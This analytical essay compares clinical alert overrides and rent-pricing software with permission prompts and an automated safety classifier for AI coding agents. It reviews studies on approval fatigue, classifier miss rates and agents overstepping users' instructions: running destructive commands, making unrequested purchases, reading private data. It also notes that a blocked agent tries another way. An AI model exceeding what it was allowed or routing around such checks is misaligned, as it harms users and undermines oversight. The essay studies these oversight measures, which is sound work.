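Participants were willing to adopt the algorithm, but they often overrode its recommendations, especially during punishments. The researchers suggest that this may be a form of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. Self-interest could also explain some of it, because a seller told to charge 4 can win customers by charging a little less, even if they trust the algorithm.

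If property managers, like these participants, mostly override to lower the price, a system that makes overriding hard would keep rents up. That fits the department's theory, but the complaint doesn't show how many rejected recommendations were for increases. The experiment was also a simplified game, in which a price of 1 or 4 has none of the consequences of leaving an apartment empty.

Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a field experiment on the profit effects of overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts, but it is only indirectly relevant because the merchants were overriding demand forecasts, not prices. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), a paper on recommendations that people follow only some of the time, reports that the overrides raised profits on some products and lowered them on others, including products in decline. This suggests that the merchants knew more than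 the tool where it had little sales history to learn from.

This gives some support to RealPage's rule that a rejection should rest on information the model couldn't have. If people add most where the data are thin, a manager who reports that the pool is closed for repairs is contributing something, while one who merely feels that the rent is too high may not be. But there is no reason to think that a written comment is a good way to tell them apart, since a manager can type "local construction" as easily as a clinician can click "will monitor."

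Partial adherence can also affect the recommendation itself. A vendor that wants a 3% rise and knows that managers usually go halfway can recommend 6%. Those managers would then raise rents by 3%, while a landlord with auto-accept and wide limits would get the full 6%. This example is hypothetical, not an allegation against RealPage, but it shows why we can't assume that a recommended price is the one the software's designer considers best. Clinical order forms differ in this respect, because nobody inflates the dose in them expecting doctors to halve it.

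### Where the comparison breaks

The maker of a drug-interaction database gains little when a doctor cancels the naproxen. Its incentive, as at the Brigham, is to include every warning. RealPage allegedly wanted landlords to accept its recommendations as a goal in itself, and it trained staff to get them to do so. Landlords who took its advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to change their leasing agents' commissions to match. A hospital that makes the recommended action easy is usually trying to protect the patient, while a pricing vendor that does so is trying to benefit the landlord or itself.

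Neither the patient nor the tenant uses the software, but a doctor owes the patient a duty of care and usually has to face her, while a property manager works for the landlord. An accepted recommendation that benefits the landlord may cost the tenant money, so a high acceptance rate, which would be welcome for a sound clinical alert, doesn't show that things are going well. Tenants have had to go to court to object. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports final approval of about $360 million in settlements with renters who accused dozens of landlords of using the software to fix rents.

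A bad default in one hospital affects only that hospital, but a bad default in pricing software could affect competing buildings. The complaint describes software that used competitors' rents and would recommend an increase when those rents rose, even if the building's own supply and demand were in balance. An increase that one manager accepted without reading could therefore have raised the recommendation for the building across the street. The opioid trials could treat each site's prescribing as independent, but a trial of auto-accept in a single city could not treat each building's rents that way, because the control buildings would be competing with the treated ones.

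Pricing errors take time to notice, and some are never noticed. If a rent is too high, the apartment stands empty for weeks, and the manager can't easily tell whether the cause was the price, the season or competition from the building next door. An apartment with too low a rent fills quickly, so nobody has reason to suspect a mistake. Doctors also seldom learn that they prescribed too many tablets, but a pharmacist often calls about a wrong dose the same day.

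Pricing has no equivalent of a chart review. RealPage's advisers judged managers' reasons for overrides, but they worked for the company that made the recommendations and applied its rules, which did not accept a mere preference for a lower rent. Antitrust law takes nearly the opposite view. Each landlord is supposed to decide for itself, and one that prefers a lower rent needs no further justification. An override can therefore be a poor business decision and still be the kind of independent decision the law is meant to protect.

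A landlord could test the value of overrides, as the car-parts retailer did, by letting managers override the software in some buildings but not others and comparing revenue and vacancies. The landlord would learn whether to trust its managers' overrides. Measuring the design's effect on tenants would also require recording the rents they paid, in those buildings and in nearby ones.

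## Do the clinical findings hold for AI agents that ask for approval?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a person's computer. The user describes a goal, and the agent chooses the steps, such as editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Before some of these steps, it shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action. Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Anthropic, the AI company that sells the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file write and shell command (an instruction to the operating system).

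A permission prompt interrupts work, as a drug interaction alert does. But a clinician who overrides an alert goes ahead with their own order, while a developer who approves a prompt lets the agent carry out its proposal, which perhaps no person has thought about. In that respect, the developer is more like a property manager who accepts every rent the pricing software recommends.

Most of an agent's proposals are harmless, just as most alerts don't apply to the patient, so clicking through quickly is usually right in both settings. Refusing takes more work than approving, because the developer has to explain what she wants instead or do the step herself. If she does nothing, the agent waits and her task stalls.

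### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it edits anything. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

If Anthropic calculated both rates the same way, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Neither post explains the calculation, and other things besides users' attention changed in that time. A better agent would propose fewer actions worth refusing. Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, also became available in late March, so some users stopped seeing prompts.

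Many other users had found ways to see fewer prompts. In August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. By Anthropic's count, 5% had rules that allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. The 97% covers only the prompts that still appeared, so the share of all actions that ran without an objection must have been higher.

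Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

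The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. The check is a second model that reviews proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries another way or asks the user. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

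The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of them, or about 5%. If a tester had reviewed every command after the classifier, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to justify a new default. Its post omits the dangerous commands, the testers' instructions and the rate at which testers refused harmless prompts. These problems are a bigger concern than chance, since a sample of 1,053 puts the testers' true refusal rate between about 11.5% and 16%.

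A greater worry is that the testers weren't working on their own code. They had nothing to lose, so they could reasonably approve a command that they would refuse in their own projects. People tend to be more careful when they are being evaluated, but the lack of anything at stake probably matters more. Developers protecting their own files may well refuse more than 13.6%, but they would have to refuse several times that share to match the classifier.

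The fall from 17% to 5% may be because testers stopped reading as the prompts accumulated. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the fall may also be because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The 97% approval rate has the same base-rate problem as a 90% override rate. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous one approves 99.9%, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. Real users approve less often than either, presumably because they also refuse harmless proposals they don't want. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the approval rate about how many dangerous commands users catch.

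The tester experiment is better evidence because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous, whereas hospital researchers needed chart reviews to find out which alerts mattered. But the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts is missing, and the result is hard to interpret without it. If testers refused 3% of those prompts, as Claude Code's users do overall, a 5% refusal rate late in a session would mean the danger had hardly affected their answers. If they refused almost none, even 5% would suggest that some were reading the prompts.

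Anthropic infers from the 39% figure that users scrutinise plans more closely than prompts. That is plausible, and one reason may be that plans show users more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with more information. But a plan also appears once per task rather than dozens of times, and users often reject one simply to revise it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user who wants changes to a plan picks "No, keep planning" and says what to change, so many of the 39% may be requests for edits rather than objections.

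The classifier's 89% probably overstates its performance in real work, because the planted commands were obviously dangerous. In its March post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Anthropic called auto mode arguably a regression for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and said it does not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

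In August, Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged. If the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions for more trivial reasons, auto mode's rate would be lower even if it were no safer.

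### Independent studies of approval

Two experiments by other researchers planted bad requests among good ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

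| Study | Who saw a prompt with a short description | Requests that should have been refused | Share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 86.4% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 online participants | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

People approved the bad request most often where such requests were rarest. This fits prediction 3, that people pay less attention as prompts become more frequent and real problems rarer, but the people, tasks and stakes also differed. Some of Yan's seven actions were hardly alarming, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls for experiments that vary the share of bad requests, which would test the prediction properly.

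That study also tested whether better information helps. Participants approved 43.3% of the bad requests when the prompt showed the exact details of the action. They approved 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done so far, and 24.2% when it organised the same log around the action's consequence. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the plain prompt to 85.8% with the most elaborate one, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. The added time matters little over 12 decisions, but a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend almost half an hour more on them.

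In real work, developers report checking some permission requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one). About three-quarters checked more closely when a request would write or delete something or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

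People usually overstate their own diligence, so the 47.7% is probably too high. The selectivity is more believable, since doctors in the Seoul emergency department also overrode irrelevant alerts more often than relevant ones. If developers do slow down for deletions, they could approve 97% of requests and still judge the few that matter quite well. But Anthropic's testers didn't show such judgement, even though the planted command was clearly dangerous.

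In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for declining attention in records of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they enter a project. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

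In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But all the main agents received updates that year, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rate rose most. Reviewers who rightly noticed an improvement would show the same pattern, and the researchers could not rule out that explanation because they had no measure of the code's quality.

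*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models what happens if reviewers tire. In the model, each prompt uses up some of their attention, so a policy that sends more actions to a person can be less safe than one that sends fewer. The paper has no observations of real reviewers, so it doesn't show how much they tire.

### Fourteenth of August

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Previously, users had to approve each action unless a rule or mode exempted it. In auto mode, an action runs unless a classifier blocks it. The change resembles the palliative care referrals in Tennessee, which went ahead unless the clinician opted out, except that the classifier checks each action first.

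Prediction 1 is that the outcome needing no action dominates, except when the default is burdensome to the user and easy to see. The old default fits that exception, because users who kept it had to click every time the agent wanted to do something, and many switched away from it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%.

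Those users may still have been paying attention. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Counting approvals doesn't capture this kind of supervision, which works for mistakes the user can undo but not for irreversible ones, such as deleting a database.

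Users stay in auto mode, the new default, if they do nothing, and they can leave it with a keyboard shortcut, so prediction 1 implies that most will stay. The design of the change would allow a fair test. Users who had never set a default went straight into auto mode and saw a notice. Users who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch, which is close to an active choice. Nothing changed for teams whose administrator had set the default.

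Anthropic also introduced the change in stages. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through cloud providers kept the old default in August, so they could have served as a comparison group, as the unchanged sites did in the Bronx opioid trial. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. Organisations whose accounts are set up for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

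None of these announcements gives the share of sessions that now run in auto mode or the number of people who switched back, so Predictions 1 and 2 are untested for the new default. On 7 August Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code users on those plans for the classifier's extra processing, so any increase in the use of auto mode may be partly due to the lower price.

Under prediction 2, a new default moves only some users, and its effect on safety depends on which ones. People who had bypassed all prompts would gain a check by moving to auto mode, but those who saved that preference keep it unless they agree to change. People who never touched the setting move automatically, including any who read every prompt. Anthropic's March post described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for these careful readers. If they are as rare as the tester experiment suggests, the change still makes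 users safer on average.

Bypassing all approval prompts has caused losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, so we can't conclude from these counts that automatic approval is riskier than answering prompts.

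### Agents that spend money

There seem to be no published approval rates for agents that set prices, and little evidence on agents that buy things. In the analysis that The Decoder summarises, software work made up almost half of agents' activity through Anthropic's public interface, while e-commerce and finance each made up no more than a few per cent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* included purchasing tasks but pooled their results with those for email and documents.

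Yan's simulated day included two purchases that nobody had requested, travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25. When a prompt appeared for every action, 12 of 34 participants approved the insurance and 11 approved the lounge pass. A second group chose in advance whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. Of the 31 who were then asked about the two purchases, 19 approved each one.

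Participants who had set rules blocked about 40% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who answered a prompt for every action. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). In a third group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions.

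Prediction 3 implies the opposite ranking. Participants who answered every prompt saw 18, of which 39% deserved refusal. The third group saw ten, of which 70% deserved refusal, yet blocked no more. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and no real money was at stake. People who had asked for a say may also have felt protected simply by being consulted. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling doesn't show whether a design works.

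Yan's result still suggests that filtering out routine prompts may not be enough to reduce approval fatigue. The clinical evidence pointed the same way, since halving Boston's interaction alerts raised acceptance only slightly. The remaining prompts may also need to look different or show more information.

### Reasons and blocks

Predictions 4 and 5 concern required reasons, and nobody seems to have tested them on permission prompts. The experiments by Anthropic and Yan, and the one with 80 volunteers, recorded whether people approved an action but did not require a reason. Yan proposes that future work collect people's reasons for approving actions, but to understand their choices rather than change them.

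Going by the clinical evidence, requiring a reason at every prompt would fail. A developer who answers dozens or hundreds of prompts a day would soon type anything to get past them, as prescribers in Riyadh did. Requiring a reason has a better chance of working on the few requests that could do lasting damage, such as deleting shared data, if the reason goes into the project's history where colleagues will read it. A trial could randomise developers to a plain prompt, a prompt with an extra confirming click, a private reason or a visible one. Comparison with the extra click would show whether any effect came from the added effort alone. The trial would also need to record refusals of harmless requests, since a form that people hate filling in will reduce good approvals too.

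Prediction 6 was that blocking an action secures compliance but moves the harm to the exceptions. The first half has some support. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested an automatic gate on two agents. In runs designed to provoke forbidden actions, the agents carried them out in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the gate, and in six and seven with it. The gate reduced legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other. When the gate had partial records of the agent's actions and blocked anything uncertain, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

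A wrong block can do more harm when no one is there to lift it. When Claude Code runs unattended, it now starts in manual mode unless someone has set another mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, it then refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it. UMass Memorial, by contrast, turned off its block on *C. difficile* tests when no approver was on duty. A late test may harm a patient, but most software tasks can wait until morning. In an attended session, a wrong block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. In Philadelphia, the doctor had to find another way herself, and one patient waited three days for an antibiotic.
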